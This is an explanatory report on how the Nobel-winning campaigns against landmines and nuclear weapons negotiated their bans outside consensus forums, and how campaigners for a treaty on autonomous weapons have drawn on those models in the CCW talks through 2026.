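# The Nobel-winning campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons as models for a ban on autonomous weapons

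## The two campaigns and what their Nobel Prizes rewarded

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) are coalitions of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that won the Nobel Peace Prize twenty years apart. The ICBL shared the 1997 prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, and ICAN won in 2017. Each award came within three months after states adopted a treaty outlawing the weapon. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty, bans the same activities for nuclear weapons and also forbids threatening to use them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

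That absence is a large part of why people who want a ban on autonomous weapons study the two campaigns. An autonomous weapon, which opponents call a "killer robot", is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, still wants a treaty, and *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) described it as emulating the ICBL in matters large and small. All three coalitions practise what campaigners call humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban or restrict a weapon because of the harm it does to people, whereas traditional arms control starts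 from the security interests of states. Human Rights Watch (2017), one of the ICBL's founders, saw ICAN's award as confirmation of the approach that the 1997 laureates had pioneered.

### The landmine campaign

In November 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which was helping mine victims obtain artificial limbs, agreed with the German group Medico International to start a campaign against antipersonnel mines. Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights joined them, and in October 1992 the six organisations issued a joint call to end the weapon's use, production, trade and stockpiling. *I humanitetens og fredens tjeneste* (Sejersted, 1997), the Nobel Committee chair's speech presenting the prize, describes how the campaign grew. Forty NGOs sent representatives to its first conference, in London in 1993, and 75 to the next,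 in Geneva in 1994. By the autumn of 1997 the coalition had more than 1,000 member groups in some 60 countries.

Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, described a coalition with no secretariat or head office. Its members met regularly to agree on strategy, then each did what suited its own mandate and country. She saw this as a strength, because no member could leave the work to a headquarters. The campaign relied on fax, telephone and post in its early years, and its close cooperation with governments came mostly from meeting officials in person, so Williams rejected the popular claim that it owed its success to e-mail.

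The members' authority came from fieldwork. Many of them cleared mines, treated the injured or ran refugee programmes in mined countries, and they reported what they saw in figures that newspapers could use, such as casualties per week, the number of mines in the ground and the years needed to clear them. The figure usually given in 1997 was about 26,000 people killed or maimed each year. The International Committee of the Red Cross also lent its standing to the campaign. It attended the CCW talks as an expert observer and made a television advertisement once states had agreed the treaty text. *U.N. Chief Kofi Annan Praises Treaty That Bans Land Mines* (The Seattle Times, 1997) describes the advertisement, in which mine victims, many of them on one leg, mass in front of the building in Ottawa where governments were due to sign.

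Survivors themselves campaigned, including Tun Channareth of Cambodia, who accepted the Nobel Prize on the coalition's behalf. The best-known supporter was Diana, Princess of Wales. On the day of the award, Crawshaw (1997) recalled in *Nobel prize is a triumph for the landmine 'good kids'* that photographs of her walking through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 had filled front pages around the world. Williams told reporters at the United Nations (1997) that the princess "gave a face to the victims", but insisted that the campaign was the work of many.

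Williams made the campaign's central argument in her Nobel lecture, which Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence* reproduces. She explained that once a soldier has laid a mine and walked away, the mine cannot distinguish another soldier from a grandmother collecting firewood, and it keeps killing after the war ends. Campaigners tied this to two existing rules of the law of war, which require combatants to distinguish civilians from military targets and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military aim. The ICBL could therefore present a ban as following from principles that governments already accepted.

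### The nuclear campaign

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' federation that won the Peace Prize in 1985, started ICAN in Australia in 2007 and modelled it on the ICBL. ICAN held its international launch in Vienna the same year. By the time of its award, it had 468 member organisations in 101 countries, according to *ICAN collects Nobel Peace Prize for treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017), by Article 36, a British member group. ICAN departed from the ICBL's design by having a staff in Geneva, under an executive director, Beatrice Fihn.

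The founders could not copy the casualty reports so easily. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both in August 1945, so there was no weekly toll to publish. ICAN relied instead on expert evidence about what a detonation would do, the experience of communities near test sites, and the testimony of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, had been a leading figure in the campaign since 2007 and accepted the prize alongside Fihn.

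ICAN used this material to shift the debate away from deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. Governments with nuclear weapons, and their allies, discuss the weapons in those terms, which makes the states that own them the experts. ICAN asked what the weapons do to people and whether rescuers could help anyone afterwards, questions on which a state without nuclear weapons has as much standing as any other. By October 2017, 127 states had endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge, a promise to cooperate in efforts to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. Stigma here means the disapproval that a ban attaches to a weapon, which may restrain even states that stay outside the treaty. Article 36 openly relied on this effect, arguing that a treaty without the nuclear powers was worth having because it would erode the legitimacy of possessing the weapons.

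A prize for a coalition can obscure the contributions of particular groups. *Japanese Non-State Actors' Under-Recognised Contributions to the International Anti-Nuclear Weapons Movement* (2022) argues that survivors and Japanese organisations were central to the humanitarian framing but worked mostly behind the scenes, and that outsiders then credited ICAN. ICAN itself specifically thanked the *hibakusha* when it won.

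### What the committee said it was rewarding

The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1997) divided the prize equally between the ICBL and Williams "for their work for the banning and clearing of anti-personnel mines". It credited them with turning a ban from a vision into a feasible reality within a few years, and said the coming treaty was "to a considerable extent" a result of their work. It also praised the small and medium-sized countries that had taken up the issue. It ended with the hope that the Ottawa process, the fast-track negotiation Canada had begun in October 1996, would win wider support, and that "as a model for similar processes in the future" it could prove decisive for disarmament. Canada's ambassador to the UN quoted that phrase at a press conference eleven days later.

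The wording is narrower than its later reputation suggests. The committee's model was the Ottawa process, in which governments did the negotiating, and the committee wrote only that this process "could" prove decisive. Sejersted went further in December, when he said in Oslo that the mobilisation seemed to form a pattern for achieving political goals at the global level. He praised the decision not to weaken the treaty with exceptions to win over hesitant states. He granted that this decision had frightened some of them off, but said the size of the support now put pressure on the larger powers.

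Sejersted also addressed the objection that banning one weapon might make other weapons, and war itself, more legitimate. He answered by comparing mines with nuclear weapons. Although nuclear weapons belong to the rich and mines to the poor, he argued, both harm mainly civilians and continue to do so for generations after a war, and protecting civilians from war has always been part of peace work. He also noted that the nuclear threat had not been realised since 1945, whereas mines were exploding every day.

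In 2017 the committee honoured ICAN for drawing attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and for "ground-breaking efforts to achieve a treaty-based prohibition". Its tone was more guarded than for the 1997 landmine prize. *The Nobel Peace Prize for 2017* (Royal Court of Norway, 2017) quotes the committee as conceding that a legal ban would not by itself eliminate a single nuclear weapon and that no nuclear-armed state supported the treaty. The committee described the prize as a call on those states to begin serious negotiations.

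The Nobel committee's chair, Berit Reiss-Andersen (2017), used landmines as a precedent in *'This Remarkable Endeavor'*. She said that people had once made similar arguments against the bans on mines, cluster weapons, and biological and chemical arms, and that most of those weapons are now far less common and their use is taboo. But she added that nuclear disarmament presents "far greater challenges".

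### What the prizes could have caused

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt the treaty text | 18 September 1997 | 7 July 2017 |
| Committee announces the prize | 10 October 1997 | 6 October 2017 |
| Treaty opens for signature | 3 December 1997 | 20 September 2017 |
| Treaty reaches the ratifications it needs | September 1998 (40 states) | October 2020 (50 states) |
| Treaty enters into force | 1 March 1999 | 22 January 2021 |

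Both treaty texts existed before the Nobel committee announced the prizes, so the prizes did not produce them. Any effects the prizes had were on signatures, ratifications, funding or press attention.

The prize may have influenced Russia's pledge to sign the landmine treaty, but Russia did not sign. Hours after the 1997 announcement, President Boris Yeltsin, who had until then opposed the Ottawa process, said in Strasbourg that Russia would sign. TIME's *Nobel Boost for Land Mine Ban* suggested that Williams's appeal to the holdouts was already working. But Yeltsin was standing beside the French president, Jacques Chirac, at a European summit, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Second Thoughts on Landmine Ban* (1997) reported that writers in the newspaper *Izvestia* thought the pledge was a gesture for Chirac's benefit. Yeltsin also remarked on "the absence of a great power", which RFE/RL took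 as a reference to the United States. The Acronym Institute's *The Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1997) recorded that the Kremlin soon said Russia would sign when "necessary conditions" existed. In November the defence minister said "not now", and in December Russia extended a ban on exporting certain mines instead of signing.

Japan did sign, and the events leading to its decision are well documented. *Why Japan Signed the Mine Ban Treaty* (Adachi, 2005) draws partly on interviews with those involved. By June 1997, 385 members of parliament had signed a petition for a total ban. On 19 September, three weeks before the prize, the new foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, publicly objected to Japan's refusal to sign, saying it made no sense to help clear mines in Cambodia and reject the treaty. In Adachi's account, Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto then told officials to work towards signing, while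 the Defense Agency held out for conditions that included 7,000 more troops and a five-year delay.

When the prize came, the Nobel Committee's chair named Japan as a country that should change course. Adachi writes that the award gave the process further momentum, but the agency went on defending mines in parliament. Its head first hinted at a change on 14 October, citing domestic and international opinion, and Japan confirmed its decision on 27 November. The order of events in the week of the prize is uncertain. Adachi writes that pro-ban lawmakers formally petitioned the government on 9 October, the day before the announcement, but one of those lawmakers, in For A Change, places their request after it. The prize probably helped Obuchi win an argument that was already going his way.

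There is less evidence that the prize influenced other governments. The White House said that President Bill Clinton felt no pressure from the award to change policy, RFE/RL (1997) reported, and the United States did not sign. Romania's president, announcing in November that his country would sign, spoke of European and Euro-Atlantic integration. The number of signatories also leaves limited room for an effect. Ninety-seven states had already endorsed a comprehensive ban at a conference in Brussels in June, and 122 signed in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Some of that net gain of 25 may be due to Princess Diana's death on 31 August or the success of the Oslo negotiations, which fell in the same period.

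The speed of ratification allows a rough comparison between the two prizes. Accepting the 1997 award, Rae McGrath of the Mines Advisory Group challenged every signatory, on behalf of the new laureates, to be among the first 40 to ratify the Mine Ban Treaty. Burkina Faso became the fortieth the following September, and Democracy Now!'s *Int'l Campaign to Ban Landmines Unveils Initiatives* (1998) reported that no major treaty had ever moved faster towards entry into force. ICAN hoped its prize would help in the same way, and *ICAN Wins Nobel Peace Prize* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) quoted one of its campaigners saying that the award would help to get countries to sign and ratify the nuclear treaty. At that point 53 states had signed and three (Guyana, the Holy See and Thailand) had ratified. The nuclear treaty took just over three years from its opening to reach 50 ratifications, while the Mine Ban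 Treaty took nine months to reach 40. Both campaigns had won the same prize, so the difference must come from something else, most obviously the weapons and the states that rely on them.

The governments that ICAN most needed to persuade were unenthusiastic from the start. Britain, France and the United States did not send their ambassadors to the prize ceremony. Japan welcomed the attention to disarmament but continued to oppose the treaty. In 2024 the committee in effect tried again by honouring Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese survivors' organisation. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had promised to "seriously consider" sending observers to a meeting of the treaty's members. *Mixed Message* recounts that Japan did not attend the meeting, which opened in March 2025.

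There is little evidence on money beyond the awards themselves, which were about $1 million in 1997, half of it for Williams, and $1.1 million in 2017. In October 1997 Norway's parliament was considering a bill to spend $100 million on mine clearance over five years, but the country had been paying for clearance since 1994. The Halo Trust, a mine-clearing charity, told Crawshaw's newspaper that the award was a disappointment. It complained that the ICBL had led people in the West to think something was being done about mines when there was only talk and paperwork.

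The political scientist Ronald Krebs, in The Conversation's *Why the Nobel Peace Prize brings little peace*, found little evidence that the prize generally raises international coverage of a winner's cause beyond the short run. The exceptions were causes that the press had neglected, such as Myanmar before Aung San Suu Kyi's award in 1991. Landmines had already been on front pages all year. The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-nuclear campaign ICAN wins 2017 Nobel Peace Prize* (2017) called ICAN "little-known" on the day it won. Krebs's pattern suggests that ICAN had more to gain from the prize, though this is an inference and not a measurement.

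The prize did give the campaigners a permanent title. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that in June 2025 Tun Channareth handed the president of the Mine Ban Treaty an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. By then, Williams had been using her title to oppose autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

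## How the two bans were negotiated without the major military powers

Both treaties began with a failed conference in a forum that decides by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". When that forum produced too little, the states that wanted a ban moved the subject to a new one where they could vote. A core group of governments set a goal and a deadline, and the other states negotiated over a text. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) traces this sequence through both cases. This is an advocate's account, since Human Rights Watch wants states to repeat the procedure for autonomous weapons, but reports from the talks support most of it.

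### Landmines

The CCW already had a protocol on mines, which its members met to strengthen in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 and in two further sessions in Geneva, the last of which ended on 3 May 1996. By then more than 40 states supported a total ban, but the revised protocol still allowed armies to use antipersonnel mines. It also defined them as mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Maslen and Herby (1998), who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the ICRC objected to the word "primarily" because a government could claim that an obvious antipersonnel mine had some other main purpose. The same review conference did agree by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, but no army depended on those.

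As the conference closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states, which took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Human Rights Watch counts 75 pro-ban states there, but that overstates their unity. Maslen and Herby list 50 full participants and 24 official observers, and the observers included Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The participants adopted a declaration promising to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then ended the meeting by challenging all governments to return to sign one before the end of 1997, 14 months away. The challenge surprised the governments in the room. Only about 50 states had publicly backed a comprehensive ban by then.

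Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a ban. The United States co-sponsored the resolution, which was not binding. Canada and Austria worked with a core group that included Norway, South Africa, Mexico, the Philippines and several European states, and its members hosted meetings on the text. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 governments sent delegations to Bonn in April to discuss how to verify compliance. Austria kept revising its draft, so the final conference started from a nearly complete treaty.

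In June 1997 Belgium hosted 156 states in Brussels, and 97 of them signed the Brussels Declaration. It called for a comprehensive ban and the destruction of stockpiles, sent the Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo, and repeated the goal of signing a treaty by the end of the year. Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote in Oslo, while the rest could attend as observers, alongside the UN, the ICRC and the ICBL. This rule denied a vote to governments that rejected the goal altogether, but not to those that accepted it and then wanted exceptions.

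The Oslo conference opened on 1 September under Jacob Selebi, a South African ambassador. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 full participants and 32 observers. The delegates adopted by consensus rules of procedure that allowed a two-thirds vote wherever consensus proved impossible. Substantive changes to the draft needed that majority, so a state that wanted an exception had to persuade others, whereas in the CCW it could have withheld its agreement. If all 90 participants voted, a change needed 60 votes and 31 states could stop it. African states, some of them badly mined, made up about a third of the participants and jointly opposed exceptions.

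### The American exceptions

The United States joined the process on 18 August, two weeks before the Oslo talks. President Clinton later described two American requests in the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997). He wanted a transition period to replace the mines protecting American troops, including those in Korea, and permission to keep a type of antitank weapon. In Oslo the American delegation also sought a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked, and an exemption for American mines stored in countries that joined the treaty.

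The Spokesman-Review reported that the United States wanted the treaty to take effect nine years after ratification. The treaty already allowed ten years for clearing mines, so full compliance could have taken as long as 19 years. The US delegation also proposed an exemption, worded to fit the Korean border, for activities in support of a UN command where a military armistice was in place.

The antitank request concerned the definition of an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with an antitank mine. The treaty permitted these devices but banned antipersonnel mines, which the American system scattered from the air together with antitank mines. The United States proposed that an antipersonnel mine lying "near" an antitank mine should count as an anti-handling device. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton objected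 that the treaty permitted other countries' antitank systems and banned his. The treaty did treat them differently, but the American system contained antipersonnel mines, which the conference had met to ban.

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of these demands, and the delegates discussed a general transition period at length. Canada's prime minister telephoned Clinton late one night to explore dropping every demand except a long deferral, an idea the ICBL and the firmest pro-ban states denounced. On 16 September the conference granted an American request to suspend its work for 24 hours. The next day the United States withdrew, and the remaining participants agreed on the text, which they formally adopted on 18 September. According to Velin, the United States withdrew to avoid forcing a vote it knew it would lose. The voting rule shaped the outcome even though the conference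 never voted.

Delegates disagreed about whether it was wise to refuse the exceptions. Many argued that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban, so weakening the text for the United States would have gained at most one signature. A senior source told Velin that the treaty's loose definitions and verification "cut the line" to Russia, China and India. Clinton complained that the main producers were absent from Oslo and said he would seek a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, which also works by consensus. Even Maslen and Herby, who welcomed the treaty, wanted to keep the CCW protocol as the minimum standard for states that continued to use mines.

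The pro-ban states compromised among themselves on the landmine treaty. Austria's first draft gave governments one year to destroy their stockpiles, and the final text gave them four. The deadline for clearing mines went from five years to ten, with extensions for heavily mined countries. Germany wanted strict verification and Mexico wanted almost none, so the compromise was annual reports and fact-finding missions that a majority of members could authorise. Members may withdraw with six months' notice, but a state at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends.

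Sources differ by one on how many states signed in Ottawa that December. The UN disarmament office's *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* gives 122. The dates in Landmine Monitor's *Status of the Convention* (2014) show 82 signatures on 3 December and 39 on 4 December, or 121 in total. Kenya became the 122nd signatory on 5 December, after the treaty had moved to UN headquarters in New York. Zambia signed a week later, bringing the total for the month to 123.

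### From cluster munitions to nuclear weapons

Norway showed that the landmine procedure could be repeated. In November 2006, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Norway announced a separate process on the last day of the meeting. Forty-six states endorsed its goal in February 2007, and 107 adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. As with landmines, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote but none was needed, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

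States seeking a ban on nuclear weapons were disappointed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a forum. The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its members to pursue disarmament, and they seek consensus at periodic reviews. At the 2010 review, non-nuclear states raised the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of the weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences on those consequences in 2013 and 2014, where victims and experts testified. The last, in Vienna, produced the Humanitarian Pledge. Like the Ottawa and Brussels declarations, the pledge united states around a goal before treaty negotiations began, but states never had to sign it to join the talks.

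The 2015 review ended without an agreed final declaration. The pro-ban states then turned to the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote and no state has a veto. First, 138 states voted to set up a working group, which recommended negotiating a ban. On 23 December 2016 the Assembly called a conference for the following year to negotiate a binding ban on nuclear weapons, as a step towards eliminating them. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the vote as 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The opponents could still refuse to attend the conference.

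Every nuclear-armed state refused to join the talks on banning nuclear weapons, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, said that dozens of countries were staying away because they were committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference met for one week in March 2017 and about three more in June and July, under Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. Human Rights Watch argues that the boycott removed the opposition to ambitious provisions. An Austrian ambassador who took part attributed the speed of the talks to the negotiators' "high unity of purpose".

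The negotiating states still disagreed on details. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, reported that Cuba and Iran wanted to ban the financing and transit of nuclear weapons, which Brazil and Mexico opposed. Sweden and Switzerland wanted stricter inspections of civilian nuclear material, which Brazil also opposed. The chair, Whyte Gómez, did not need unanimity, but she wanted to come close to it, so she left out the contested proposals.

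### How the voting rule worked

On 7 July 2017 Whyte Gómez asked whether there was consensus on the treaty. The delegates answered with a standing ovation, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty adopted* (2017), but the Netherlands asked for a vote. The Dutch delegates said the treaty conflicted with their country's NATO obligations, contained provisions nobody could verify, and might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the vote, 122 states supported the treaty, the Netherlands opposed it, and Singapore abstained because the conference had not adopted provisions it wanted.

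UN conferences normally leave abstentions out of the count, so the nuclear ban treaty needed two-thirds of 123 votes, or 82. It received 122, 40 more than required. Under a consensus rule, the single Dutch objection would have blocked it. Singapore's abstention would not have counted against the treaty under either rule, since a state that abstains does not object.

The boycotting states could not have defeated the treaty just by attending. If 35 more states, as many as had opposed the mandate in December, had joined the Netherlands in voting against it, the 122 votes in favor would still have exceeded the threshold of 106 out of 158. Opponents needed 62 votes to block the treaty. But by attending they could have slowed the talks, proposed amendments and put pressure on allies, so the boycott probably made the text stronger and the negotiation quicker.

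Human Rights Watch also argues that the possibility of a vote affects negotiations even when no vote is held. Under consensus, it says, a powerful state can block a proposal with few consequences for itself, while a small one may hesitate for fear of alienating an ally. Where a vote is possible, an isolated state has a reason to compromise. The Oslo negotiations only partly support this, because the United States modified its demands but then left. Human Rights Watch also draws its lessons from three processes that all produced treaties. Without cases in which willing states left a consensus forum and failed, it is hard to tell how much the voting rule contributed and how much the outcome depended on so many states already agreeing.

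States had voted on weapons treaties before, although the Arms Control Association called the Oslo process unprecedented in arms control. The conference took its rules from the negotiations on the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and Maslen and Herby regarded majority decisions as a return to the traditional way of making the law of war. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, compared the landmine ban with the 1899 Hague bans on expanding bullets and poison gas, which states also adopted by majority vote and without the support of many major powers.

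### The two routes compared

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Failed forum | CCW review, 1995–96 | Non-Proliferation Treaty review, 2015 |
| New forum | Independent conferences hosted by willing states | Conference called by the UN General Assembly |
| Condition of entry | Support for the Brussels Declaration | None, but the mandate fixed the goal |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds if consensus failed; no vote held | Two-thirds; 122 to 1, with one abstention |
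| Duration | Eleven and a half months from Axworthy's challenge to adoption | Six and a half months from mandate to adoption, after preparation since 2013 |
| Who stayed away | China, Russia and India took no full part; the United States withdrew | All nuclear-armed states and all NATO members except the Netherlands |
| Campaigners' access | Observers at the talks, and members of some national delegations | Open sessions only; excluded from closed talks on the text |

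The two boycotts differed greatly in scale. Britain and France, both permanent members of the UN Security Council, negotiated the landmine treaty and signed it, as did most of NATO. The American delegation took part until almost the end. The landmine process therefore included several states that had to give up weapons they owned. The states that adopted the nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up, which helps explain how they finished in four weeks of meetings.

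Campaigners also had more influence in Oslo than in New York. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included an NGO representative in their delegations, and some of these representatives negotiated as full diplomats. The ICBL, though formally an observer, won a provision on helping survivors return to social and economic life. An American negotiator complained that NGOs had "virtually equal status" and called the talks a "free for all". In New York, ICAN and the ICRC could speak in the open sessions of the nuclear conference, but governments settled the final wording in closed sessions that excluded both.

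## How campaigners against autonomous weapons have used the two models

The campaign against autonomous weapons grew out of the landmine movement. NGOs led by Human Rights Watch formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Mary Wareham, its first coordinator, and Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, had both worked on the landmine campaign in the 1990s. Jody Williams joined through the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women laureates that co-founded the coalition. According to the group, the coalition soon had 54 member organisations, including Amnesty International, and was active in 25 countries.

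Members of the nuclear campaign also joined the campaign against autonomous weapons. Article 36, a member of ICAN, was a founding member of Stop Killer Robots. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won its prize, later founded Lex International, a Geneva group that promotes and funds work on international law. Max Tegmark is a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. When the institute congratulated ICAN in 2017, he said he had enjoyed collaborating with the campaign. Fihn and Tegmark both now press for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

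In May 2014 Williams took a joint statement by more than 20 peace laureates to the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) lists the ICBL among the signatories, along with Desmond Tutu, F.W. de Klerk and Lech Walesa. The doctors' federation that had started ICAN also endorsed the statement. The laureates called for a ban on weapons that could select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term for the human judgment over force that they want the law to require. States still disagree about exactly what the term means. The laureates warned that such weapons could start an arms race, make it easier to go to war and shift more of the burden of fighting onto civilians.

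Williams pointed out that CCW members took only seven months after the coalition's launch to agree to hold talks. She credited the landmine and cluster munition campaigns with making governments more willing to accept NGOs in such discussions. The quick start was a success, though agreeing to talk committed governments to very little. A Norwegian member of parliament later nominated Stop Killer Robots for the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, which went to two journalists. Any member of a national parliament can make a nomination, so it is little indication of the committee's views.

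### What campaigners say the precedents teach

After states adopted the nuclear ban treaty, Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, drew six lessons from it for autonomous weapons. The first was that a weapon is much easier to prohibit before anyone uses it. Nearly 72 years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the treaty. In that time, nine more states built nuclear weapons, and the world's arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads before shrinking to about 15,000. The group concluded that states should have banned the weapon in 1945.

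This argument uses the nuclear case as a warning, but the case is weaker evidence that an early ban would have worked. As Mines Action Canada itself notes, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in 1946, supported nuclear disarmament. Only one country had the bomb then, and the resolution did not stop others from building it. The landmine ban is not evidence that early bans succeed either, because armies had already used mines for decades. The better precedent is the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which the ICRC (2026) cites as proof that early action works. It also cites the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that treaties can outlaw unacceptable weapons. But states agreed the laser ban by consensus inside the CCW, so it does not support the campaigners' other argument, that willing states should negotiate outside it.

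Several of the Canadian group's lessons are about whose arguments are taken seriously. It expected ICAN's focus on harm to people to change the debate on autonomous weapons as well. It argued that defenders and critics of nuclear deterrence both start from values, and so rejected the idea that the defenders are realistic and the critics emotional. It also saw a colonial attitude in the assumption that a few states can be trusted with weapons that others may not have. In 2016 a British ambassador had said that the states seeking a nuclear ban, unlike those opposing it, had no security concerns. As a remedy, the group proposed a forum open to all states and "blockable by none".

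The group also argued that governments should listen to scientists. More than 3,000 scientists had signed a letter supporting the 2017 nuclear negotiations, and thousands of AI and robotics experts had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The group's last lesson was that stigma can affect states that do not join a treaty. It cited the hostile reactions of Britain, France and the United States to the nuclear treaty, which it took as a sign that they expected the treaty to affect their standing. But they could have been hostile for other reasons, including the ones the Dutch delegates gave when they voted against the treaty.

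In 2022, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked states to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW and copy four features of the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapons negotiations: a common purpose, decisions by majority vote, a clear and ambitious deadline, and wide participation by states, international organisations and NGOs. They argued that the CCW lacked all four.

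Campaigners had recent examples of obstruction at the CCW. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt a meeting's agenda because sanctions, imposed after its invasion of Ukraine, had kept its officials from travelling to Geneva. Two of the five days passed without formal discussion, and the other three were held informally behind closed doors. In July Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on a draft report, but other governments objected and the chair let the NGOs continue. The states also disagreed about the basic aim. Russia said autonomous weapons had an advantage because they could not "panic" like humans, and Cuba replied that panic might be a good thing.

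Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic expected even supporters of a treaty to worry about abandoning the existing forum, the CCW, and about the legitimacy of a new process and who would take part in it. They answered that earlier processes outside the usual forums had produced treaties, whereas nine years of discussions in the CCW had not produced even a voluntary commitment. This is a good reply to governments that stay in the CCW out of loyalty or habit, but a weaker one to those that stay because the military powers are there.

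After a CCW conference failed to open negotiations in December 2021, the coalition issued a press release, which appears in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, comparing the situation to the conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Amnesty International UK condemned the failure in similar terms. The coalition thought a process outside the CCW was likely in 2022, citing calls for new law from ministers in Austria and New Zealand and promises of action by the new governments of Norway and Germany. But no government started one that year, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions.

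### From a total ban to two tiers

The Stop Killer Robots coalition originally demanded a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. This followed the form of the Mine Ban Treaty, but the coalition wanted the ban in place before the weapons came into use. By 2022 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic were asking for a more complicated, two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate all others so that humans keep control of them. The coalition has also adopted this approach, and its statement on a 2025 General Assembly resolution described the approach as part of the common ground that states had reached.

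States were moving the same way. In July 2022 one group of eight states proposed a CCW protocol with both prohibitions and regulations, and seven European states submitted a similar paper. Italy said the approach would preserve human control without inhibiting technology. It appeals to governments partly because they can support it and still expect to keep many of the systems they are developing. Stop Killer Robots has welcomed support for negotiations from states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

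With a two-tier treaty, the campaign can no longer ask for one simple thing. In Oslo the pro-ban states could treat any request for an exception as an attack on the treaty. A two-tier treaty permits some autonomous weapons, so negotiators have to decide which ones, and a government can dispute that choice while claiming to support the goal. The demand closest to the landmine ban, a prohibition on weapons that target people, has made the least progress. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), its briefing for the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not addressed this demand in the text they were drafting.

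### The talks in Geneva

Government experts discussed autonomous weapons informally under the CCW from 2014 to 2016, and the members then set up a formal group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group was still meeting when the Sixth Review Conference opened in December 2021. Most members wanted a legally binding instrument, but the conference agreed only that the group should "consider proposals" for another year. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible.

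In 2023 the CCW's members gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that wanted voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair began circulating drafts in 2024. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states were saying so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

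The progress brought campaigners back to a forum that some of them had given up on. Human Rights Watch (2026), which had urged states to leave the CCW, asked CCW members in January to adopt a negotiating mandate at their November conference. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had also jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

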